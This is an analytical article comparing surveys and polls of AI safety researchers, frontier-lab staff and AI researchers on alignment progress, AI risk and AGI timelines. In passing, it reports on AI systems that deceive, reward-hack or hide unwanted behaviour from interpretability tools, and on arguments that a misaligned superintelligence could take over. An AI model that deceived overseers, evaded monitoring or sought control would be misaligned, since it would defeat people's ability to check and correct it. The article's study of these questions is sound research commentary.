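Most AI safety researchers don't think alignment research is on track. AE Studio reported that fewer than one in ten of the alignment researchers it surveyed in 2024 thought the field would solve alignment before AGI arrives, though respondents were more hopeful about significant progress by then. Nobody appears to have put the same question to a broad group of safety researchers since. The 2026 evidence comes from CaML's polls on narrower questions and from memos that attendees wrote for the Summit on Existential Security.

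### How AE Studio ran its survey

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop used an anonymous online form that took most people 10 to 20 minutes. AE Studio recruited respondents through a LessWrong post titled *Survey for alignment researchers!* When a reader of the post asked whether someone who had only taken an introductory course counted as a researcher, the company encouraged "anyone who is associated with alignment" to respond. But respondents were eligible for the $40 donations only if a grant currently funded their alignment research, according to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*.

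Most respondents were under 30, and about 40% had been in the field for two years or more. Even so, 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. (The section "Who is asked, and who answers?" discusses how well they represent the field.)

Respondents rated statements such as "I think that alignment research is on track to solve alignment" on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They later used the same scale to guess the community's views.

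### Solving alignment or making progress

"Fewer than one in ten" of the roughly 125 respondents would be at most 12 people. AE Studio's website still uses the figure, but now as the share of researchers who expect existing methods to be enough. The survey statement was about whether alignment *research* is on track. Someone who expects the field to invent much better methods in time would agree with the survey statement but disagree with the one on the website.

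In an open letter, AE Studio also calls the respondents "top alignment researchers", which is too favorable a description for people who answered an open post. The website gives the figure in the present tense, although the figure is more than two years old. Still, a more senior sample would have had to answer very differently for a majority to say that alignment research is on track.

The pessimism wasn't mainly due to short timelines. Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years, so many of them must have thought five or more years of further work would probably not be enough.

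Yet they were fairly hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before AGI, or at least "explicitly not pessimistic", as Berg and colleagues put it. The two answers are compatible because solving alignment is much harder than making significant progress on it. A researcher might expect the field to get good at catching models that lie, for example, and still doubt that anyone will know how to make a superintelligent system trustworthy.

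Respondents also generally disagreed that current research covers the range of plausible approaches well. Berg and colleagues conclude that the field should pursue more neglected approaches, which is what AE Studio itself works on. The answers about coverage support this conclusion more than the answers about being on track do, because a field that is behind schedule could also put more people on its best existing approaches or try to buy more time. Over 60% of these respondents favoured buying time by pausing or dramatically slowing AI development (see "Does the work match the priorities they state?").

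In their written comments, respondents complained that the field is poorly coordinated, has no consensus on strategy and has no objective way to measure whether research has helped. Because Berg and colleagues had strong opinions of their own on the subject, they had a language model summarise these comments. The lack of an agreed measure of progress also affects how to interpret the main result, since someone who says the field is off track is mostly judging how hard the rest of the problem will be.

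### Which research directions they favoured

The survey also asked how promising various lines of research were. Respondents ranked four broad groups in this order:

1. Understanding existing models: evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, and interpretability.
2. Controlling the AI: training or editing models so that they don't deceive people and keep the intended goals in unfamiliar situations.
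3. Making the AI solve it: using AI systems to supervise other AI systems or to do alignment research. The best-known example was "superalignment", an OpenAI programme.
4. Theory: designs whose safety someone could prove mathematically, and work on corrigibility, which means an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

MATS, a training fellowship for alignment researchers, reported in a comment on the AE Studio survey results that its summer 2024 applicants and prospective mentors had priorities similar to those of the survey's respondents. This supports the results, but the two groups probably overlapped, since respondents directed 26 of the 93 donations to MATS.

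AE Studio's own neglected approaches would mostly fall into the theory group, which ranked last. Berg and colleagues caution that the ranking reflects only what the current, idiosyncratic set of researchers thinks, and doesn't mean everyone should take up interpretability. They suspect that people favour evaluations and interpretability because the work brings quick, measurable and prestigious results. That may be true of some people, but they offer no direct evidence of motives. A researcher could also favour this work because every other approach needs some way to check whether it has succeeded.

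People can often tell that their work is falling short before they know what would work better. Berg and colleagues could therefore reasonably give more weight to these respondents' view that the field is off track than to their opinion of what to work on.

### What they got wrong about one another

Respondents guessed the ranking of research directions very accurately. They did worse on several other subjects:

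| Subject | Respondents' own views | Their guess about the community |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within five years | Most didn't expect it | Most people expect it |
| Alignment research that might also make AI more capable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Whether advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive | No | Yes |
| Significant alignment progress before AGI | Fairly hopeful | Less hopeful |
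| Whether alignment should draw on more disciplines | Over 55% agreed | Lukewarm |
| High intelligence as the quality that makes someone most effective | Less important than they guessed | More important than it was |

The five years in the first row ran to early 2029. Most respondents did not expect AGI by then, but they thought this was a minority view. Most attendees of the 2026 summit would have agreed with them, since the median date they gave for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033.

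Berg and colleagues think the answers about capabilities reflect a belief that capabilities research is moving so fast that anything alignment researchers add would hardly matter. A simpler explanation is that almost any useful work on AI has *some* chance of making it more capable, so a strict rule against work that might do so would shut down most of the field. Two respondents found these statements unclear, which may have added noise.

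AE Studio has a stake in this result as well. It now argues that alignment will last only if it also makes models more capable, because developers would otherwise remove it as they improve the model. A field that refused to do anything that might advance capabilities would have little use for AE Studio's programme.

It is unclear how much alignment researchers overestimated the value their community places on intelligence, because two versions of the results differ. The version on AE Studio's website, which leaves out the effective altruists, reports that respondents overestimated it by a factor of about 2.5. The original version, which covers both groups, gives that figure for the effective altruists and describes the alignment researchers' error as less dramatic.

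There are at least two possible explanations for the wrong guesses. Respondents described their community as overly influenced by a few thought leaders, so they may have guessed the views of the people they hear from most. Or the guesses may have been more accurate than they appear, because the question was about the whole alignment community and Berg and colleagues could compare the guesses only with respondents' own views. If well-known researchers expected AGI sooner than the mostly young respondents did, a guess could have been right about the community and still have been counted as wrong. Berg and colleagues found that excluding some respondents didn't change the key results, which is some evidence against this second explanation, but that check can't account for researchers who never answered.

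The five-point scale probably didn't cause the errors by itself. Respondents couldn't enter a guess such as "40% agree and 60% disagree", but someone who believed that would presumably choose "somewhat disagree", which is on the correct side. On AGI and capabilities, the typical guess was on the wrong side.

### Personality and opinions

Another part of the form tested personality and moral values. Compared with the general population, the alignment researchers were more prone to negative emotions, more open to ideas, more conscientious and more extraverted. About 55% called themselves politically progressive, and only four called themselves conservative. Researchers who led organisations were markedly more optimistic than the rest, though the questions were about their general outlook on life, not alignment.

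A machine-learning classifier could use these scores to predict respondents' opinions on alignment better than chance. But some of the individual links are weak. People who cared less about future rewards were more likely to see promise in theory, but the correlation was only 0.19, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation in opinions of theory. The reported p-value was 0.03, so a link this strong would turn up by chance about 3% of the time if there were no real one. Berg and colleagues explored dozens of possible links, so they should expect to find a few like this by luck.

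In the survey, women were slightly less inclined than men to see alignment as controlling AI rather than coexisting with it. Men made up 84% of the sample and outnumbered women about nine to one, so the comparison is based on the answers of roughly a dozen women.

### CaML's 2026 polls

CaML, which aims to make AI systems compassionate, polled its 14 panellists privately. It advertised the open polls on LessWrong, Astral Codex Ten and the Effective Altruism Forum, so "the community" here means interested readers, many of whom may not work on alignment.

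Everyone answered on an 11-point scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports results for these five statements, among others:

| Statement | Community | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion should be one of the traits that alignment promotes | 89% agreed, mean +2.4 | not asked |
| Deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools | 84% agreed | mean +0.4 |
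| Research on s-risks is making good progress and is on track | mean −2.0 | disagreed |
| At the margin, work on s-risks matters more than work on existential risk | mean −1.2 | mean +1.2 |
| The AI safety community neglects non-human suffering | divided | divided |

S-risks are risks of astronomical suffering, for example among digital minds. "At the margin" refers to the best use of the next dollar, so a voter could think existential risk is the bigger problem and still agree with the fourth statement.

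The statement about interpretability is the most relevant to whether alignment is on track. Interpretability was among the favourite approaches in AE Studio's survey, and one of its main attractions is that it might expose an AI that behaves well only because people are watching. CaML asked people to think of roughly the next two years, and 84% of voters leaned towards the view that deceptive AIs would be able to defeat interpretability tools in that time.

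The 84% and the panel's +0.4 are different kinds of figure, and they could even describe the same group. Suppose 84% of a group vote +1 and the other 16% vote −3. The mean is:

0.84 × 1 + 0.16 × (−3) = 0.36, or about +0.4

Even so, the gap between voters and panellists is probably real, because CaML ranks this as the community's second-strongest result, after one with a mean of +2.4. The panel's mean is also very imprecise, since it comes from 14 answers with a standard deviation of 2.6. If the panellists were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 1.5 points either way, so a panel like this could easily lean slightly towards disagreement.

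The panellists' comments help explain their doubts. One thought AIs would learn to hide from the tools only if developers applied strong training pressure or gave an AI a lot of influence over training, for instance by letting it train its successor. This panellist expected the tools to keep working if developers took reasonable precautions. Another predicted an arms race between the AIs and the tools. Voters who hadn't thought about such conditions may have taken the statement to mean that a sufficiently clever AI could hide *something*, which is much easier to agree with.

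Only 3 of the 73 people who voted (about 4%) thought s-risk research was on track, and none of them agreed strongly. AE Studio found a similar share for alignment research as a whole. One respondent also gave a similar reason, a lack of clear feedback loops.

The panel's support for putting the next dollar into s-risks reflects who was on it more than what the field believes. A reader, Howie Lempel, counted about five panellists who mainly study animal welfare or digital sentience, one who works on astronomical suffering and at least one more who is unusually focused on suffering. That is about half the panel, and Lempel doubted that anyone would say close to half of core alignment researchers work on these topics. If those seven had averaged +3.6 and the other seven had matched the community's −1.2, the panel's mean would have been exactly +1.2. CaML accepted the criticism and now describes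 most of the panel as focused on s-risks. The panel's makeup matters less for the interpretability question, because concern for animals gives a panellist no obvious reason to lean either way.

An earlier round of polls shows how hard it is to measure people's overall optimism with statements like these. In June, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) asked in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* whether robust alignment requires some intervention during pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training. Michael Dickens, later one of the 14 panellists, replied that he didn't expect any current approach to work, and that a successful one would be "something completely different". Brazilek explained that "disagree" was meant to cover both Dickens's view and the view that later training is enough. So someone who thought alignment was nearly solved could have given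 the same answer as someone who thought the field hadn't started on the real solution.

### Can AI systems do the research?

In their memos for the February 2026 summit, attendees disagreed about how well alignment is going. Some thought alignment could be solvable and that developers had substantially reduced the worrying behaviour seen in models trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful results. Others thought that today's models are meaningfully misaligned, and that the same flaws would be an existential danger in more capable models. The organisers' summary doesn't give the number on each side.

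Researchers also disagreed about whether AI systems can do most of the remaining alignment research themselves. Some memos described this as a workable strategy, while sceptics asked how it differed from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best. In AE Studio's 2024 ranking, making the AI solve the problem came third of the four groups, but by 2026 it was one of the main topics of debate at the summit.

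Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, makes the optimistic case in *Alignment is not solved*. He concedes that research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, may be hard to automate because nobody knows how to score it reliably. But he thinks developers could get around this by training models on examples of good taste, or by letting them try many ideas, most of them bad, and filtering the results. They could then have the models repeat the most interesting experiments many times. Even if taste stays hard to automate, he argues, researchers would get far more done once AI handled all the engineering.

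Repeating an experiment is a good way to catch a fluke, but it protects less reliably against a mistake that every copy of a model makes, or against a model whose goals favor a particular result. The plan therefore depends partly on how much people can already trust the AI doing the research.

A researcher who teaches an AI safety course argues in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that current alignment is not good enough for AI to take over alignment work. Models still deceive people and engage in reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. They are also far less reliable than high-stakes uses require. Developers will also need to monitor and align large systems of interacting agents, whereas alignment work has traditionally dealt with one model in one conversation.

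Some experimental evidence has appeared since the summit. Anthropic had AI agents work as automated alignment researchers on ten common failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The agents had to devise further training to fix each failure. Anthropic scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour it closed. For example, a method that raised safe behaviour from 60% of tests to 90% would close 30 of the 40 missing points, or three-quarters of the gap.

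The agents' methods improved safety without making the models less capable, and they beat ideas from experienced human researchers. The best method still worked in a separate audit based on longer conversations and on a model 4.5 times as large.

These results are impressive, but they come from a company that would benefit if automated research worked, and they involve failures that people had already identified and could measure. Leike's hard case is research that nobody knows how to score, and the sceptics at the summit were worried about systems far more capable than those in the experiment. So the results are better evidence that AI can speed up alignment engineering than that people can safely leave the rest of the problem to AI.

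## Do views differ by employer?

Views differ by employer in at least one case. In a May 2021 survey, staff at MIRI gave far higher estimates of the danger from AI than respondents at other organisations. It is much less clear whether views differ between researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, because nobody appears to have published a survey of all three that uses the same questions about risk.

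### What Bensinger's survey found

Bensinger asked how likely the future is to turn out drastically worse because of too little technical safety research (the research question). He told people to compare our future with one in which civilisation makes a huge effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working for 200 years before AGI arrives. The median answer was 20%. He also asked how likely the future is to turn out drastically worse because AI systems don't do what their deployers intend (the misalignment question), and the median answer was 30%.

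He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI, while representatives at OpenAI, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the other three organisations passed the questions on to their colleagues.

Of the 44 respondents, 27 chose to name their employer, and none of them named DeepMind. Either nobody at DeepMind answered the survey, or those who did were among the 17 who left the field blank.

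Bensinger plotted each person's two answers as a point on a chart, with a colour for each employer. He also worked out averages on the misalignment question for some of the groups:

| Employer | Misalignment question: mean | Misalignment question: median | Some individual answers (research / misalignment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI (5 people) | 80% | 70% | |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% | 25% / 30% |
| FHI | | | 10% / 10% (two people), close to that (two more), 10% / 15%, 20% / 40% |
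| CHAI or UC Berkeley | | | 10% / 15% |
| Open Philanthropy | | | 20% / 50% |
| All named employers except MIRI (22 people) | 28% | 26% | |
| No employer named (17 people) | 45% | 35% | |

Unless MIRI's mean of 80% is rounded, all five people there gave at least 60%. Five answers with that mean add up to 400 points. The median is 70, and the two highest answers can't exceed 200 points between them, so the two lowest must add up to at least 130. Neither of those can be above 70, so neither can be below 60.

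Answers that high were less common elsewhere. The 22 people at other named employers had a mean of 28%, or about 610 points in total, so at most ten of them could have answered 60% or more. Including the other five, at most 15 of the 27 people who named an employer gave such answers. If 15 did, five people picked at random from the 27 would all be in that group less than 4% of the time. The real figure is surely much lower, because if ten people had answered 60%, the other twelve would have had to average almost 0%.

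MIRI's higher answers are also unlikely to be a pattern that someone found by searching through the data. Bensinger invited readers to guess the results beforehand, in *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, and one correctly expected MIRI's answers to be much higher than everyone else's.

The gap might still be exaggerated. Bensinger sent the survey to 17 people at MIRI, so 12 of them either didn't answer or didn't name their employer. If all 12 had held the average view of the other named employers, the mean for MIRI as a whole would be 43%, well above 28% but far below 80%. Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, also warned that knowing he thought the risk was high may have influenced respondents. His colleagues were the most likely to know this, though I doubt it could explain a gap of about 50 points.

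The mean answer among people who named no employer was between MIRI's and everyone else's. They may have been a mixture of typical MIRI staff and typical staff from elsewhere, in which case about five of the 16 who gave usable answers would be from MIRI. Alternatively, worried people at other organisations may have preferred not to say where they worked (see "Do respondents say what they think?").

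The mix of employers also affects the survey's overall mean, which would have been 35% instead of 40% without the five answers from MIRI.

### How little small groups can show

Bensinger's test of his 2017 forecast shows how uncertain such small numbers are. He had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would put the chance of a drastic loss from unsolved technical problems above 10%. In 2021, 19 respondents said they did technical or strategy research and named one of those organisations, and 11 of them (58%) gave more than 10% on the research question.

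If the 19 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be about 36% to 77%, just below the 80% forecast. If the true share were 80%, a random sample of this size would give 11 or fewer out of 19 about 2% of the time.

But at least two of the eight who fell short, one at CHAI and one at FHI, answered exactly 10%. Counting them raises the share to 13 of 19, or 68%, with an interval of about 46% to 85%, which includes 80%. So whether the forecast failed depends partly on whether it was about "more than 10%" or "at least 10%", and few people who answer 10% mean it that precisely.

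The kind of work people do may also matter. Of the 15 technical researchers, 10 gave more than 10%, compared with one of the other four respondents. An organisation that employed mostly strategists could look less worried than others just because of the work its staff do, though four people are far too few to show that strategists are less worried.

Comparisons between employers are weaker still. The 27 people who named one were spread over five employers, or between five and six people each on average. If three people in a group of five gave more than 10%, the 95% interval for that employer would run from about 23% to 88%. And suppose someone compares two employers with five respondents each:

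| People who gave more than 10% | How often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large |
|---|---|
| 4 of 5 against 1 of 5 | 21% |
| 5 of 5 against 1 of 5 | 5% |
| 5 of 5 against 0 of 5 | 0.8% |

So even a gap of four against one is weak evidence. Five employers also give ten pairs to compare, so a 1-in-20 coincidence in one of them wouldn't be surprising.

Only MIRI's answers were different enough to stand out despite this. For example, OpenAI's median of 26% is higher than most of the known answers from FHI, but a couple more replies from either could have reversed the order.

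### Eight people at DeepMind

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* reports a poll the team ran in 2022, in which eight members rated 43 arguments by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, for why AGI would probably destroy humanity. The poll roughly compares the views of DeepMind staff with those of MIRI's best-known pessimist.

The team agreed with much of Yudkowsky's case. Members mostly accepted that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could easily take over, and that training an AI towards a goal doesn't guarantee that it will pursue that goal. They disagreed with him most about the remedy. He argued that someone would have to use an aligned AGI for a "pivotal act", a drastic step that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one. Several members thought people could end the danger more gradually, for example through regulation and agreements between AI companies.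 They also rejected his claim that a world likely to survive would already have a plan.

The poll lists nine arguments with the most agreement, four with the most disagreement and 16 as the most controversial within the team. The controversial ones included whether the world could cooperate to avoid building AGI, whether an AI's abilities would outrun its alignment, and whether a powerful AI would think in concepts alien to people. Eight colleagues on one team were divided over some of the field's central questions, so knowing that someone works at DeepMind evidently doesn't reveal much about their views.

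The ratings probably make the team look closer to Yudkowsky than it was. Members often agreed with an argument as stated but thought it mattered less for the overall risk than he did, and the poll used a single scale for agreement and importance. The team member who ran it later wrote that separate ratings would have been better. That person also hoped other groups would copy the survey, but none did, so there are no ratings from OpenAI or MIRI to compare with DeepMind's.

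A more recent view from DeepMind, though only one person's, comes from Rohin Shah, who heads its AGI safety and alignment work. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default, but that he finds it plausible enough to justify a lot of work on preventing it. Wiblin presents this view as a departure from what most people in AI safety think.

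### Signatures from the frontier labs

In July 2026, employees of frontier labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,300 by September, according to Fortune (2026).

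The signatories' employers are public, even for the 267 who signed anonymously. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on launch day. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, reprints a slightly later count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, in which Andrew Trask divided the signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures in the saved copy | Signatures in Trask's count | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
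|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 199 | 10,219 (DeepMind) | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | not counted | not counted | |

Trask calculated Google's share by dividing signatures from anywhere in Google, including its cloud business, by the headcount of DeepMind alone, so DeepMind's own share must be lower.

Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's, and with hundreds of signatures from each company, the gap can't be due to chance. But it may not reflect a difference in opinion, because the letter, unlike a survey of a known group, didn't record who disagreed. The 90% of Anthropic's staff who didn't sign may have disagreed, never seen the letter, or agreed and not bothered to sign. If half the staff at each company supported the letter, and one supporter in five signed at Anthropic but only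 one in fifteen at OpenAI, the shares would be 10% and 3.3%, almost exactly what Trask found.

Support from management could easily affect how many supporters sign a letter, and both companies endorsed this one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Urgency also matters. In November 2023, about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter demanding Altman's return after the board dismissed him. The drop from 90% to 3% doesn't measure how much more they cared about Altman than about AI risk.

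Most of the people in Trask's headcounts aren't safety researchers, and neither are many of the signatories, who include recruiters, salespeople and data engineers. Anthropic's share could be higher because it employs proportionally more safety researchers, because its other staff are more worried, or both.

The signatories also disagree with one another. As thezvi points out, the letter separates preparing to slow down from slowing down, so people can sign it without accepting any particular view of the risk. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, says the signatories he had spoken to don't want a pause. But one OpenAI signatory wrote that he was afraid of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown soon.

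Views differ even within a single company. In the comments that akrolsmir saved, one Anthropic employee writes that the current pace isn't yet dangerous, while another calls the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans "insane and suicidal". Shah signed, and so did Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, whose warning about extinction drew much attention in September.

MIRI's staff, the most worried group in 2021, aren't in these counts because the letter was for employees of AI companies. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter understated the danger.

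An anonymous survey inside the companies would be better evidence, but the ones that exist or are under way won't settle whether views differ by employer. In early 2026 Anthropic polled 16 of its staff about what its model Claude Opus 4.6 could do, not about how worried they were. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company relied mainly on this poll to judge how far the model could automate research. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is surveying employees at six frontier labs about how their companies handle risk. It has told them that it won't compare or rank companies, which may encourage frank answers but also means that its report probably won't show how the companies differ.

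### Why colleagues might agree

Suppose a good survey found that staff at one organisation were much more worried than staff at another. The difference could have at least three explanations, and how much weight it deserves depends on which applies.

People may choose employers who already agree with them. MIRI's leading figures argued publicly for years that AGI would be extremely dangerous, so few people would have applied there without taking the argument seriously. People also leave employers they disagree with. Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI according to Axios, signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee and resigned in September 2026. A survey of Anthropic's staff that October would not include him. If enough people like him left, the company's average estimate of the risk would fall without anyone changing their mind.

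Colleagues may also persuade one another, since they read the same internal documents, argue with each other and hear most often from the same few senior people. If that is why they agree, the same estimate from twenty colleagues is much weaker evidence than the same estimate from twenty people who reached it independently, because one mistaken argument could have convinced all the colleagues.

The job itself may also give people a motive to hold a view, or evidence for it. Someone with valuable shares in an AI company has a motive to believe that building AI is acceptable, and someone whose salary depends on donations to prevent a catastrophe has a motive to believe that one is likely. But employees of frontier labs also see unreleased models and failed experiments that outsiders don't. If that is why their estimates differ, outsiders should probably give those estimates more weight.

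A single survey can't distinguish these explanations, because all of them predict that colleagues will give similar answers. Distinguishing them would require surveying people when they are hired and again later. Suppose staff at one organisation give a mean risk of 60% and staff at another give 20%, but the same people gave means of 50% and 25% on their first day. Then 25 points of the 40-point gap existed before they started work, and the other 15 appeared afterwards.

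Following new employees who joined different teams at the same company would help explain where those 15 points came from. They would have similar pay and shares but different colleagues, so if their views moved towards those of their own team, persuasion would be the likely cause. It would also help to follow people who leave, because a view they held because of their salary should weaken once they work elsewhere, while one they were persuaded of should last. Applicants who were narrowly rejected would make a useful comparison group, since they wanted to work for the same employer but never did.

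Nobody seems to have collected data of this kind. My guess is that self-selection explains most of the gap for MIRI, because its position was so well known and unusual. It is hard even to guess for the frontier labs. Anthropic's higher share of signatures could mean that worried people prefer to work there, that people become worried after they join, or that signing a letter is easier when the chief executive already has.

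## How do their views compare with those of effective altruists and other AI researchers?

AI safety researchers tend to think catastrophe is more likely and AGI is closer than AI researchers in general do. But the gap on the chance of catastrophe is smaller than the public debate suggests. In December 2024, the median AI researcher put the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 10%. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett found the same median among safety researchers in 2020. The two groups differ more in how much they worry about the risk and how strongly they want to slow AI down.

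### The chance of catastrophe

Most of the evidence on AI researchers in general comes from AI Impacts, which has surveyed them four times since 2016. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading venues responded. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 1,321 of them estimated the chance of future AI advances causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...". The median answer was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a Harvard study that cites the result.

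AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It emailed 19,874 people and 2,052 replied, leaving 1,580 after it removed those it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the same extinction question was now 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the survey.

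The median doubled, but opinion moved much less than that. People mostly answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from one popular answer to the next when only a few answers change. In 2023 AI Impacts used three versions of the extinction question, and about 47% of answers across them were 10% or higher. In 2024 the share was 51%, which is more than half, so the median had to be at least 10%. With samples this large, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of four or five points, so AI researchers probably became somewhat more worried.

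The gap between AI researchers and safety researchers depends on which survey of safety researchers is used. The 2020 survey also asked about a catastrophe at any time, and its median was the same as the 2024 median for AI researchers, though its mean was slightly higher (23% against 18%). At the Summit on Existential Security in February 2026, the median was 25%, two and a half times as high. But the summit question included causes other than AI, and attendees answered it 14 months after the AI researchers were surveyed. Timing also weakens the 2020 comparison, because the safety researchers answered more than four years before the AI researchers did, and before ChatGPT existed.

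The clearest difference is at the low end of the estimates. Nobody at the summit answered below 5%. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked its respondents to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, and 42% gave less than 5% to the worst outcome. Many AI researchers regard the danger as remote, but almost none of them appear in surveys of the safety field.

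Safety researchers and other AI researchers overlap a great deal at the high end of risk estimates. In 2024, 26% of the AI researchers who answered put the chance of extinction or something similar at 25% or more. That is about 390 people, over six times as many as answered the summit poll, and most of them probably don't work on safety.

Estimates of extinction alone are much lower in every group. Grace and colleagues recount a 2022 forecasting tournament in which people estimated the chance that AI would make humanity extinct by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk, but there were only 15 specialists, too few for that difference to mean much. The median was far lower, at 0.38%, among 88 superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events.

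### When they expect AGI

The closest concept to AGI in AI Impacts' surveys is "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents' combined forecast gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. That date moved up to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the 2024 survey.

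| Survey | Fielded | What would have to be possible | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | Automating more than 90% of the job roles in the 2025 economy | 2033 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2042 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper than people in every occupation | 2098 |
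| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Summit attendees expect AGI nine years earlier than AI researchers do, but part of that gap is because the researchers were surveyed 14 months earlier. The researchers' date moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and five years earlier in the next 14 months. If it had moved by another five years by the time of the summit poll, it would have reached 2037, only four years after the attendees' date. The summit poll's threshold was also 90% of jobs instead of all of them, which should make its date earlier.

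The summit defined AGI by job roles, which makes its question look more like AI Impacts' question about occupations, so the two could just as easily be compared. AI researchers' answer to the occupations question was 2098. The gap between the two groups is therefore either nine years or 65, depending on which AI Impacts question is used. Nobody has explained why researchers in the same survey gave dates 56 years apart for two milestones that sound nearly identical (see "How much do the answers depend on the wording?").

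The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a fixed panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median AGI date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives this century. The median expert put the chance of AGI this century at 80%, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), whereas the typical summit attendee's estimate passes 50% in 2033.

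The panel's experts probably expect slower progress than the people at the summit, because differences between the two definitions seem unlikely to explain the whole 17-year gap. The institute's definition is stricter in requiring AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every relevant occupation, which might account for several years. But it leaves out mainly physical work, which the summit's definition includes, so robotics can't explain the gap.

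The superforecasters on the panel expect faster progress than the experts. Their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success is 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. Yet superforecasters gave by far the lowest risk of extinction in the 2022 tournament. This and the weak correlation among summit attendees suggest that people who expect powerful AI sooner don't always consider it more dangerous.

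Some of the panel's figures are forecasts of what panellists themselves will say. The 80% is the chance that most of them will *agree* that AGI exists before 2100. Using the same method, the institute had earlier asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI was progressing rapidly. The average answer was 23%, which the institute's report at first presented as a probability. The institute corrected the wording after criticism, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel. The expected share is different from a probability, because someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would also answer 23%.

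The most recent poll of AI researchers, conducted by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, gives much earlier dates. Of the 103 researchers polled, 22% said that AGI already exists and another 44% expected it within five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Today's best models arguably come close to that, so the poll is weak evidence about the more demanding milestones in the table.

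### What worries them most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), the largest survey of AI researchers, found that only 3% named existential risk as their main worry, which seems at first to contradict AI Impacts. The team, at University College London (UCL), emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but only 5.3% finished it.

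The 3% comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories, with up to three categories per answer. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3.4%. The survey had no question about how likely an existential catastrophe is.

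The answers were split among so many categories that no worry could get a large share, and several categories besides existential risk cover what safety researchers mean by the risk from advanced AI. "Alignment and control" got 4.0%, "advanced AI" 2.0%, "safety" 1.6% and "disempowerment" 1.0%. One answer under "safety" was that AGI is coming and people aren't ready for it. Adding these four to existential risk gives 12%, or a little less if some answers fell into two categories. Some who named malicious use may also have had engineered pandemics in mind. The share who worry most about advanced AI is therefore probably nearer to one in ten than to one in thirty, but still a small minority.

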